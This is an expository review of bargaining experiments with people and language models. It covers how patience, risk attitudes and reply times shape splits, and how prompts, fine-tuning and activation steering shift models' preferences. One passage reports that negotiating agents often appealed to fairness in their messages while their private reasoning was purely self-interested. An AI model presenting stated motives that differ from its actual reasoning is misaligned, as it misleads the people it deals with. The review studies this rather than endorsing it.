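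The random ending accounts for much of the difference between an advantage of less than 3.5 percent and theoretical splits of 90 to 10. Suppose everyone discounts at 1 percent a week, or about 4 percent a month, and nobody has present bias. If refusals only postponed payment, a weekly player who opened would demand 80 percent and a monthly player 20 percent. But both players also face the same 25 percent chance of losing everything after a refusal, which matters far more than a few weeks' delay, so the predicted demands become 60 and 55 percent. The students' gap of 2 or 3 points is roughly half the predicted gap, though this comparison is only a rough guide because their real discount rates are unknown.

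### Patience that the other side can see

Manzini (2001), in *Time preferences*, found no effect of patience. Manzini first measured how heavily each participant discounted delayed money, then had pairs play a game with two rounds. An agreement in the first round paid out the next day, and one in the second round paid out a month later. The players who made the first offer knew their opponents' discount factors, but their offers were almost unrelated to those factors. When Manzini instead imposed a monetary cost of delay, as most experimenters do, that cost did affect how people bargained.

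Several differences between the two studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. Anyone can see that waiting a month is worse than waiting a week, but working out what an opponent's discount factor implies takes some thought. Measured discount factors are also inaccurate, and patient people may differ from impatient ones in other ways, such as their attitude to risk. Finally, Manzini's earliest payments came the next day rather than immediately, and Kim and colleagues' weekly players lost most of their advantage under similar conditions.

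Kim and colleagues also measured the patience of some of their participants after the games. The more patient participants tended to demand more, but the relationship was weak and mostly not statistically significant. The delay that both sides knew about mattered more than a player's private level of patience. This fits the theoretical result that a party gains when the other side believes it is patient.

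### Shrinking sums and fixed costs

Most experimenters reduce the sum after each refusal, often by a different percentage for each player, rather than delaying payment. In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, Ochs and Roth (1989) found that the theory predicted little in such games. The player who made the first offer had an advantage whether or not the theory predicted one. Players also rejected offers and then proposed terms that would give them less money than they had just refused, which suggests that they cared about more than the money.

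The theory failed even more badly in a 1990 experiment by Eythan Weg, Amnon Rapoport and Dan Felsenthal, which Zwick and Mak describe in *Gaming with Fairness*. Pairs bargained over 60 Israeli shekels. In one condition, each refusal reduced the value of the opener's share by 10 percent and the opponent's by 50 percent. In another, the percentages were reversed. The theory predicts that the opener gets 91 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second, but openers got smaller shares when they were the more patient side.

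A wish for equal payoffs would explain this. After one refusal, an even split of 100 would be worth 45 to the patient player and 25 to the other. For both to end up with about 32, the patient player must get only 36 percent. Zwick and Mak report that a model based on equal payoffs fitted the results well. A later experiment that replaced the shrinking sum with a risk of breakdown had similar results.

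The same three researchers then charged each player a fixed amount per round, and the theory predicted the results much better. Pairs divided 30 shekels, and in one condition each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. The theory predicts that the player with the lower cost will get practically everything. Zwick and Mak report that, with experience, these players got nearly that much. They consider this strong support for the theory, but the experimenters called the support limited.

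Zwick and Mak's explanation is that the weaker player can restore equality only in the game where the sum keeps shrinking, because refusing every offer eventually reduces both payoffs to zero. With fixed costs, each refusal widens the gap between the players, by 2.4 shekels in the example.

The option to quit bargaining makes a large difference, even if people rarely use it. In a 1994 experiment by Weg and Rami Zwick, pairs divided $20, and each round cost one player 10 cents and the other $2. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with nothing but the costs of the rounds so far. The theory predicts that this option has no effect, because the high-cost player would gain nothing by quitting. But by the third game in which the low-cost player made the first offer, 59 percent of the pairs without the option gave that player at least 80 percent of the money, while none of the pairs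 with it did. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

People also consider the cost of refusing an offer. In a 1999 experiment by Zwick and Xiao-Ping Chen, each refusal cost the two players different fixed amounts. The weaker players sometimes refused an offer and then proposed terms that left them worse off. They did this less often when refusing cost them more, and more often when it cost the stronger player more. The stronger players also lowered their demands more readily after a refusal if refusals were expensive for them.

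### Fear of breakdown and optimism

In Murnighan and colleagues' experiments, risk aversion affected bargaining in the direction the theory predicts. At the stakes they used, however, it may have mattered less than focal points, which are divisions that stand out to both sides, such as an equal split. An AI agent that is indifferent to risk could therefore gain less than Nash's solution predicts if an obvious compromise is available.

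Risk aversion is also difficult to distinguish from pessimism. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, gives an example in which failing to agree leads to a lottery that pays 100 or 200 with equal probability. A risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would settle for 150. Someone with square-root utility would settle for 146, but would also hold out for 150 if they wrongly believed that the chance of getting 200 was 54 percent. An observer who saw only their offers could not tell the two apart.

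Dickinson measured both risk aversion and optimism. Participants first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds. The average participant was risk-averse but optimistic about what would happen if the talks failed, and optimism had the stronger effect. Optimists took tougher final positions and reached agreement less often. Risk aversion had no significant effect on how often participants reached agreement, though there was some evidence that it led to softer positions and lower earnings.

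These results suggest that a person facing a risk-neutral agent might be optimistic enough to hold out for a better deal despite fearing a breakdown. Holding out would protect the person from some bad deals but would cause some talks to fail. Dickinson concludes that making the result of a dispute more predictable encourages settlement more effectively than making it more frightening. An agent could apply this by showing a seller reliable evidence of what other buyers pay.

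### Hesitation and reply time

People take longer over close decisions, so the time someone takes to refuse an offer can reveal how tempting it was. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, studied this in a game where a seller names a price and, if the buyer refuses, a second one. Only the buyer knows what the good is worth to them. A buyer who valued the good at 50 typically refused a price of 40 faster than one who valued it at 60, because the second buyer was giving up a larger gain.

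Sellers used buyers' reply times when the experimenters drew attention to them. They reduced the price less after a slow refusal, so a buyer who refused slowly might get a second offer of 30 where one who refused quickly would get 20. Buyers refused faster once they knew that sellers could see their reply times, but the times still revealed something about how much they valued the item. People who decide faster also make more mistakes.

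Players who could see reply times from the start showed little sign of using them when nothing drew attention to them. In an online survey, though, nearly half of respondents said they paid attention to reply times when bargaining. Konovalov and Krajbich also cite data on millions of eBay negotiations, in which sellers took longer to refuse high offers than low ones. An AI agent could record every reply time and compare it with thousands of others, which a busy human seller is unlikely to do. Sellers could protect themselves by answering at a fixed time of day.

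Being slow can also be an advantage. In Leng (2023), *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time*, either player could make an offer at any moment, but then had to wait before making another or accepting the opponent's. A longer wait increased the waiting player's share, which supports the theoretical argument that a party who is hard to reach has the advantage. A lower discount rate also increased a player's share, but having both advantages had a weaker effect.

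### When the opponent is a machine

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) found that people offered robot players only a little less than they offered each other. If fairness were the only reason people offer more than the theory predicts, they should have offered the robots much less, since software has no feelings to hurt and no use for money. The experimenters also recorded which information people looked up on the screen, and found that they did not look far ahead. Much of what looks like generosity may therefore be habit or a failure to work out the theoretical offer.

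When people trained to reason backwards from the last round bargained with untrained people, offers ended up about halfway between the usual amount and the theoretical prediction. An agent that calculates correctly might gain a similar advantage over an untrained person, whatever its patience or attitude to risk.

A computer can also change what people regard as a normal split. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants played eight practice games against a computer and then 16 against people. The player in one role had a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, and the theory predicted payoffs of 8 for the more patient player and 2 for the other. Participants who had practised with a computer programmed to aim for payoffs of 4 each stayed close to that result. Those whose computer had been programmed to aim for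 8 and 2 kept agreeing on about 7 and 2.5. When the experimenters swapped the discount factors, so that the theory predicted 4 each, people who had learned the unequal split moved steadily towards the equal one. A firm whose agents made the same unequal offer to everyone might similarly get people used to it, though 24 games in a laboratory are weak evidence about a market.

Whether people accept an agent's advantage may depend on where they think it comes from. Zwick and Mak argue that people tolerate an advantage that belongs to the opponent, such as a good alternative or low costs, more readily than one that comes from the rules, such as the right to make the last offer. They compare the first to having taller players on a basketball team and the second to playing on a sloping court. A piano seller could see an agent's endless patience as either kind of advantage, and none of these experiments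 tested which view people take.

The experiments also cannot separate the weaker side's resistance from the stronger side's restraint. Many of Kim and colleagues' weekly players opened with an offer of an even split, before their opponents had refused anything. An agent without this restraint could demand 80 percent every time. It would also lose little when a person refused, and Zwick and Chen's participants were less willing to resist opponents who lost little. In the fixed-cost games, which come closest to this situation, people who could not quit often accepted a very small share.

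## The patience and risk attitudes of language models

In theory, patient and risk-neutral bargainers have an advantage, but an AI agent gains it only if it behaves that way, and a language model may not. Researchers test this by asking models the questions that economists ask people. They offer a model a choice between a safe option and a risky one, or between a small sum now and a larger sum later, and infer its attitude from many such choices. Newer models are much closer to risk-neutral than older ones, but their answers still depend on the subject of the question and sometimes on its wording.

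### A choice between two portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary, and the model had to answer with a single letter. For the seven open models, they read the scores that the model assigned to "A" and "B" before answering, which show how strong its preference was. For the five closed models, they repeated each question and counted the answers.

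They assumed that a model values a portfolio at μ − b(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. They then looked for the b that best fitted the choices. A risk-neutral model has a b of zero, and a higher b means more risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another has an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 35 percent. A model prefers the second only if its b is below about 0.0056.

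All twelve models were risk-averse. The risk-aversion estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which would choose the second portfolio, to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, which would choose the first. Models from the same developer could also differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an estimate of 0.007, while GPT-4o mini had one of 0.004.

No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk, and the models' rankings were rarely circular. But the strength of their preferences shifted with features that should be irrelevant. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between those two. When two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Among the open models, position alone decided 14 percent of choices between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one, and 42 percent when the two were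 about equally attractive. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders so that this effect would cancel out in their estimates.

The wording of the prompt still affected the estimates. Presenting the same portfolios as a compact list reduced the estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral, and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Asking for an explanation before the answer reduced Llama's estimate to 0.0050 but raised that of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 0.0079 to 0.0097. Rewording can therefore change one model's estimate by more than the fourfold range between models, so the ranking does not reliably predict which model would be most cautious under a different prompt.

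### Newer models and expected value

Buchanan and Foster chose models that answer without reasoning first, and several were already old. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In their basic test, a model chooses between a 50 percent chance of winning 20 game tokens and a sure amount that varies from 5 to 15. The lower the sure amount at which the model gives up the gamble, the more risk-averse it is. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 on their scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

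Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the higher one. Most of the older models could also do the calculation, but they more often let the details of the scenario override it. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher average, its explanation ignored the scenario 35 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5.6. Relying on the calculation would also explain why rewording the question hardly affects most of the newer models, since rewording doesn't change the averages.

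The models are less risk-neutral in situations that resemble an agent's work. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8 percent less than the average to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10 percent less to accepting 24 percent less. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to neutral in nearly every realistic scenario, but strongly risk-averse when they chose an investment for a teachers' pension fund.

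Some models also became more cautious when they chose for a person. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.1 when the tokens were its own and 8.0 when they belonged to a human. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 9.6 and 7.8. GPT-5.6 made no distinction. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

Caution of this size would reduce a bargainer's share modestly. If Opus 5 were as averse to risking a breakdown as it was to gambling with a person's tokens, Nash's solution would give it about 44 percent of the surplus against a risk-neutral opponent, compared with a third for the piano seller with square-root utility.

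These tests also don't measure how well a model estimates risk, because they state the odds. In a negotiation, an agent has to estimate for itself how likely a refusal is to end the talks. A model that calculates perfectly but overestimates this risk will still concede too much.

### Money now or money later

The evidence on patience is less consistent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh in which language models were less patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found them more patient. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, the models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's.

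In the usual formula for such questionnaires, a sum that arrives after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its amount now. People had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in a month was worth about $72 to them now, compared with between $88 and $95 for the models. If a person and an AI agent bargained at these rates, the agent would get between 75 and 89 percent of the surplus in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers.

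The models probably do not have a single discount rate that would carry over to bargaining. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, a small model became more present-biased and a larger one became more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not fit any orderly pattern of discounting. Qwen3 8B was the clearest exception. It consistently required a larger reward for a longer wait, but even its discounting changed when the experimenters switched its reasoning on.

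A model can also show a low discount rate because it fails to take time into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. Qwen3 4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Among 30 models, only those from leading developers, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95 percent of the time. An agent that ignored deadlines as Qwen did would be a poor negotiator for the tenant who has to move out by Friday.

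An agent that bargains for someone also needs an estimate of what waiting costs that person. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models what payment a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment, and varied only the user's country. For European users, GLM-5.2 accepted about $6 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about $21. Every model set a higher price on Europeans' time than on the time of people from any other continent. Mistral Large 3 gave averages between $9 and $18 under two wordings of the question, but under a third it gave $25, the most the experiment allowed, for all 193 countries. If users don't state their own cost of delay, their agent's patience may therefore depend on the model and their nationality.

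### From stated choices to conduct

A question about whether to take money now or later gives both sums and both dates. In a negotiation, the model has to recognize that it loses something by going another round, predict the other side's next offer, and compare that with the current one. A model could choose $110 next month over $100 today every time and still accept the first reasonable price, because it doesn't expect a better offer if it refuses or because its training made it agreeable.

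A model may state consistent preferences but not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to each of seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted about 94 percent of further choices. But the study is about a gap between such preferences and behaviour, as its subtitle indicates.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers in 15 standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description of a model's behaviour in one game helped to predict its behaviour in the others. The tests concerned fairness and the environment rather than risk or delay, and the games did not involve haggling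 over a price. Still, the result suggests that how a model bargains in one setting predicts how it will bargain in another better than its answers to questions about lotteries do.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

The easiest way to change a model's attitude is to describe the attitude you want in the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that emphasized the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future, but only partly adapted their choices to a person's identity and location.

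In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models set the minimum price for an item in an auction. A higher minimum brings in more if the item sells but makes a sale less likely. Models told to seek risk set higher minimums, while models told to avoid risk set nearly the same minimums as those given no instruction. Telling models to avoid risk may have made little difference because they were already cautious. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a discount factor stated in the prompt could have a large effect on the split.

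Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two risk attitudes, one nearly neutral (b = 0.0001) and one more averse (b = 0.0045). For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly an investor with the target attitude would prefer one over the other. They then trained the model until its scores for "A" and "B" differed by the corresponding amount, and penalized it for favouring a portfolio because of its position on the list.

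On pairs that the model had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560, which miss the targets by 13 percent and about 1 percent. The reported standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, put both targets just outside the 95 percent confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that they lie within them. The misses are tiny compared with the change from the original 0.0091. Training took less than three hours for each version and almost eliminated the model's preference for one position. But the experimenters tested only portfolios, so nobody knows whether the nearly neutral version would also hold out longer for a better price.

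### Steering

A third method, called steering, leaves the model's weights as they are and alters its internal activity while it runs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave Qwen3 32B hundreds of questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a project, one answer was about the next 30 days and the other about the next 10 years. They averaged the numbers in a given layer over all the long-term answers and subtracted the average over all the short-term answers. This gives a direction from short-term towards long-term answers. Adding a multiple of it to the layer's numbers as the model writes should make long-term answers more likely, and subtracting it should make them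 less likely.

Mráz and Shenk then tested the model on 768 choices between money now and money later that were not used to build the direction. Without steering, it chose the later sum 55 percent of the time. Strong steering towards the long term raised this to 80 percent, and equally strong steering towards the short term lowered it to 36 percent. On average, the later sum had to be 2.7 times the immediate one before the unsteered model would wait. This fell to 1.1 times with long-term steering and rose to 8.3 times with short-term steering. Adding a random direction of the same size had smaller and inconsistent effects.

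The strongest steering was large, at between a third and two thirds of the normal size of the layer's activity. Steering also affected performance on a trip-planning test. Moderate steering towards the long term helped the model meet more common-sense requirements, but very strong steering made its plans worse. Mráz and Shenk also warn that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive than short-term ones, so the direction may represent more than patience.

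Steering can also change a model's answers about itself without changing its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four small open models and tested them with personality questionnaires and two games. In the games, a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward, but may lose by going too far. Steering directions built from descriptions of adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from a model's own choices in one game changed its behaviour in that game in all 16 tests, but they had little effect on the questionnaires, and their effect in the other game was only 7 percent as strong.

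Mráz and Shenk's direction transferred better, from project plans to sums of money, but in both cases the model stated a choice between two described options. The results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a firm wanting a bolder negotiator should build the direction from decisions made while bargaining and check the prices the agent gets rather than its self-reported boldness.

The three methods also differ in who can use them and how long their effects last. The piano buyer can write a prompt and delete it just as easily when the seller holds out. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a developer who offers it as a service, and the new attitude remains even when the prompt doesn't mention risk. Steering requires access to the model while it runs, and whoever has that access can turn the steering up or down between messages. A fine-tuned attitude is therefore the hardest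 of the three to abandon mid-negotiation, which would make it the most useful as a commitment if the seller could verify it.

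## Bargaining experiments between language models

Liang and Xu tested directly whether patience helps a language model in bargaining. They had two models bargain and varied how patient each one was by stating both sides' discount factors in the prompts. The more patient side got more, but in most comparisons its advantage was less than half of what theory predicts.

### A supply contract with announced patience

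In Liang and Xu's game, a retailer's agent buys a product that costs the seller $30 a unit to make and sells for $60 in the shop. The two agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. A contract for 80 units for a total of $3,600 gives the seller a profit of $1,200. If demand is high, it gives the buyer an expected profit of about $960.

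The agents take turns making offers, with messages attached, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each side's score is its profit multiplied by its discount factor once for every round after the first. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 would score $960 for the contract above in round one but $154 in round three.

Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium that Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu derived for this game in 2015. The equilibrium predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average and a split that depends heavily on patience, much as in Rubinstein's model. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first bargained against copies of themselves, in 240 negotiations each.

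| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Predicted buyer share | Actual buyer share | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 2.6 |

Between the first row and the last, the buyer's share fell by 31 percentage points, compared with a predicted 78. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 triples its loss per round and should have halved its share, but the share hardly changed. It fell clearly only when the factor dropped to 0.4.

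Even so, the models followed the theory better than the people in the 1990 experiment with shrinking shares, where openers got less when they were the more patient side.

### Patience compared with the choice of model

Liang and Xu's analysis explained only 15 percent of the variation in shares, and announced patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained portion. The other 85 percent includes chance and differences between providers. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

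In another 1,440 negotiations, the three providers' flagship models bargained with each other. Buyers got 80.6 percent when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 46.1 percent when the factors were reversed. In equilibrium, they would get 91.4 and 13.1 percent, respectively.

The impatient buyers' result looks especially far from the theory, partly because Qwen3-Max was a weak seller. It kept only 27 percent of the surplus on average, so buyers did well in these pairings whatever the discount factors. The difference between the two conditions, 34.5 percentage points, is a better measure of the effect of patience. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 67 percent to about 26 percent, a difference of 41 points. Across the three sets of negotiations, patience therefore had between 40 and 52 percent of its predicted effect.

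Some models adjusted to the announced factors much more than others. As a buyer, Gemini 3 Pro raised its offer by $7.60 a unit over the talks when it was the impatient side, but by only $2.10 when it was the patient one. Qwen3-Max conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 in every condition. A more patient seller could therefore gain a lot against Gemini but rather little against Qwen.

### Why the splits are more equal than predicted

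One cause is statistical. If theory predicts that a buyer will get 91 percent, random errors can raise its share by at most 9 points but lower it by much more. Shares varied widely in every condition, so random errors alone would pull the averages towards the middle.

The models also seem to have used rules of thumb instead of working out the equilibrium. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the quantities that suit high and low demand. In the equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, so the buyer's response reveals whether its demand is high or low.

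Ideas of fairness probably contributed too, since GPT-5.2 often reasoned about fair splits. But an appeal to fairness can also be a tactic. Liang and Xu used another language model to classify the transcripts, and it labeled 56 percent of turns as ones in which an agent appealed to fairness in its message while its private reasoning was purely self-interested.

An agent that identifies its advantage still needs its opponent to concede. Gemini 3 Pro discussed the difference in patience and claimed between 82 and 92 percent of the surplus in its first offers. Yet its results as a buyer were further from the equilibrium than those of the other two flagship models, because it did well even when it was impatient. With a discount factor of 0.4 against the seller's 0.9, it still got half the surplus. Its opponents either didn't identify its weak position or didn't exploit it.

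The more equal splits did not necessarily help impatient buyers. When models bargained against themselves, buyers with a discount factor of 0.4 got 40 percent of the surplus instead of the predicted 13 percent, but they reached agreement later than predicted. To such a buyer, a 40 percent share is worth 16 percent of the surplus in round two and 6 percent in round three. Across all these negotiations, the agents lost about a third of the possible surplus, mostly through delay, whereas they would have lost less than 4 percent in equilibrium. More reasoning shortened the talks somewhat, from an average of 2.95 rounds at GPT-5.2's lowest reasoning setting to 2.53 at its highest, with no significant change in the split.

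### Bargaining without discounting

Liang and Xu also removed every mention of patience from the prompts and counted profits in full no matter when the agents agreed. Talks then took 4.02 rounds on average, compared with 3.39 when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Agents settled in the first round half as often, but they reached a deal in 98 percent of negotiations.

Without discounting, whoever can make the tenth and last offer should in theory get nearly everything. Buyers had this position in half of the negotiations, so each model's buyers should have averaged roughly half the surplus. Instead, buyers averaged 92 percent when Qwen3-Max played both sides and 39 percent when GPT-5.2 did. Both figures are within two percentage points of the results with discounting.

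Two copies of a model therefore seem to share expectations about the split that have little to do with delay. Such a convention can settle a negotiation between agents that lose nothing by waiting. The split need not be equal, but the convention works only if both sides share it. Qwen3-Max got a much smaller share as a buyer, around 60 percent, against other providers' flagship models.

### When to misstate an owner's patience

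An agent's strategic patience, the discount factor it acts on, can differ from its owner's real discount factor. To find out when a difference benefits the owner, Liang and Xu gave one agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other agent at 0.9. They then calculated what the resulting deals were worth to an owner whose real factor was 0.9 or 0.7.

Sellers usually did best with the highest setting, 0.9. When the owner's real factor was 0.9, matching it worked best on average for all nine models. When it was 0.7, seven of the nine did best by overstating it as 0.9, and the other two by matching it. Liang and Xu tested no setting above 0.9, so a seller with a real factor of 0.9 could not overstate it, and the first result doesn't show that matching is better than overstating.

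The best setting was less predictable for buyers. With a real factor of 0.9, GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models did best when the setting matched the real factor, but the other five models did better by understating their patience. GPT-5-mini, whose buyers earned about $655 when it bargained against itself, gained an average of $234 per negotiation from a setting of 0.7. With a real factor of 0.7, matching was best for four models, overstating for three and understating for two.

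Understating patience should hurt a buyer in Rubinstein's model, because the seller would respond by demanding more. It often didn't, and the pooled results suggest why. Buyers who appeared less patient, with a discount factor of 0.7, got about the same share as buyers with 0.9, but they settled sooner and failed to agree slightly less often.

These gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results. The other side's owner also never responded to the chosen setting. The best choice could change if sellers learned that many buyers understate their patience, or if both owners adjusted their settings.

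### Announced numbers and real delay

A discount factor in a prompt is part of a scoring rule. When a buyer with a factor of 0.4 refused an offer, the next round began within seconds, and the delay caused no missed deliveries or extra storage fees. Liang and Xu therefore describe the discounted results as a stress test of how agents bargain when delay sharply lowers the value of a deal, not as an estimate of anyone's time preferences.

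The losses in the experiment are also far larger than most real losses from a single exchange of messages. A discount factor of 0.4 means each refusal destroys 60 percent of a party's gain. A retailer might face something similar if every counter-offer took a month to approve and the goods had to arrive before Christmas. A 60 percent chance that each refusal ends the talks would reduce the expected gain by the same amount, although the experiment never ended talks at random.

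Two procurement agents that answer within a minute would have discount factors very close to 1. In Rubinstein's model, if one agent lost ten times as much per round as the other, the more patient agent would get about 91 percent of the surplus. Liang and Xu didn't test discount factors this high, but their results give little reason to expect such an uneven split, because agents that lost 30 and 10 percent per round divided the surplus almost equally.

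Both agents in the experiment also received the same two numbers and had no reason to question them, so each knew how patient the other was. A real seller might suspect that the buyer's agent is bluffing. Liang and Xu left for later work the case where agents don't know each other's patience.

The prompt also told the models that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder, yet buyers got 54 percent when they made the first offer and 53 percent when the seller did. This suggests the models weren't simply acting out whatever the prompt suggested. The effect of patience is therefore evidence that models can use a stated cost of delay, at least when it is large and both sides know it.

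### Patience described in words

An earlier experiment did the reverse and inferred the discount factor from the price. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now a very old model, haggle over an item. The seller made the first offer, and each side knew the other's limit. The prompts contained no discount factors. In one version, both agents were told to be patient, and in another, that they were busy and should close the deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

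In Rubinstein's model, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus if both sides have the same discount factor δ. Busy sellers got about 78 percent, which implies a δ of about 0.28. Patient sellers got about 63 percent, which implies 0.59. As the theory predicts, making both agents more patient reduced the advantage of going first.

The estimates are hard to believe as measures of patience. Even a factor of 0.59 would mean that an agent told to be patient gave up 41 percent of its gain to avoid one more round. The calculation attributes the seller's whole advantage to impatience, but a high opening price could also have influenced the buyer in other ways. When Deng and colleagues hid the buyer's limit from the seller and left both agents busy, the seller's advantage disappeared. For that result, the same formula would imply perfect patience, though it doesn't strictly apply when one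 side is less informed.

Both agents always received the same instruction, so the experiment also can't show what a patient agent would gain by bargaining with a busy one. It does show that ordinary words can affect how a model bargains, which is useful because an owner is more likely to write "I'm in a hurry" than to specify a discount factor.

### Known costs, deadlines and firmness

Results from a larger set of games suggest that knowing the other side's patience makes models' splits less equal. In the *GLEE* benchmark (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), 13 models played about 33,700 games of dividing a sum of money. Each side's discount factor was 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and only some games revealed the opponent's factor.

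Shapira and colleagues scored equality on a scale where an even split gets 100 and a 60–40 split gets 96. Revealing the discount factors lowered this score by about 3.5 points and the agents' combined discounted payoff by 1 to 3 percent of the sum. This would make sense if agents used the information to demand more from impatient opponents. But the benchmark's main results don't report how the factors affected each side's share, so the extra inequality may not have favoured the patient side.

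When models knew that the game would stop after 12 rounds, their combined payoff was lower by about 3 percent of the sum being divided than when they didn't know the limit. How equally they split the sum barely changed.

Other experiments had no cost of delay and compared how firmly models bargained. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models haggled over goods from Craigslist and Amazon in 15,000 negotiations. Each model was given only its own price limit, and each negotiation lasted up to ten rounds.

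OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions but still got 77 percent of the surplus in its deals. It closed 96 percent of the sales in which both sides could gain, so its high opening price rarely drove buyers away. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. In each round, it gave up about two thirds of the remaining gap between its offer and its limit. It got 24 percent of the surplus and failed to reach a deal more often than any other model.

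Bergemann and colleagues call the number of rounds an agent keeps bargaining its "temporal patience", and the models with larger shares tended to bargain for longer. Temporal patience differs from a discount factor because these agents lost nothing by bargaining for another round. The number of rounds also depends partly on how the talks go, since an agent that holds out for a better price will take longer. Five models are too few to separate the effect of persistence from that of opening offers or general skill.

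A firm buyer can also gain from a seller's failure to respect its own limit, regardless of either side's patience. In some negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so no deal could benefit both. GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of these when the buyer was o3.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues organized a competition that produced even more negotiations, 182,812 according to Liang and Xu, between agents that 286 people had designed through prompts. MIT Sloan reports that the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Warm agents generally did better than cold or ruthless ones because they reached more deals, while dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Dominant agents also tended to have long conversations, which more often ended without agreement. The prompts differed in many ways at once, so these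 findings are associations, and the competition didn't vary the cost of delay. The findings still suggest that an agent can hold out for a better price without being hostile, but may lose the deal if it just keeps arguing.

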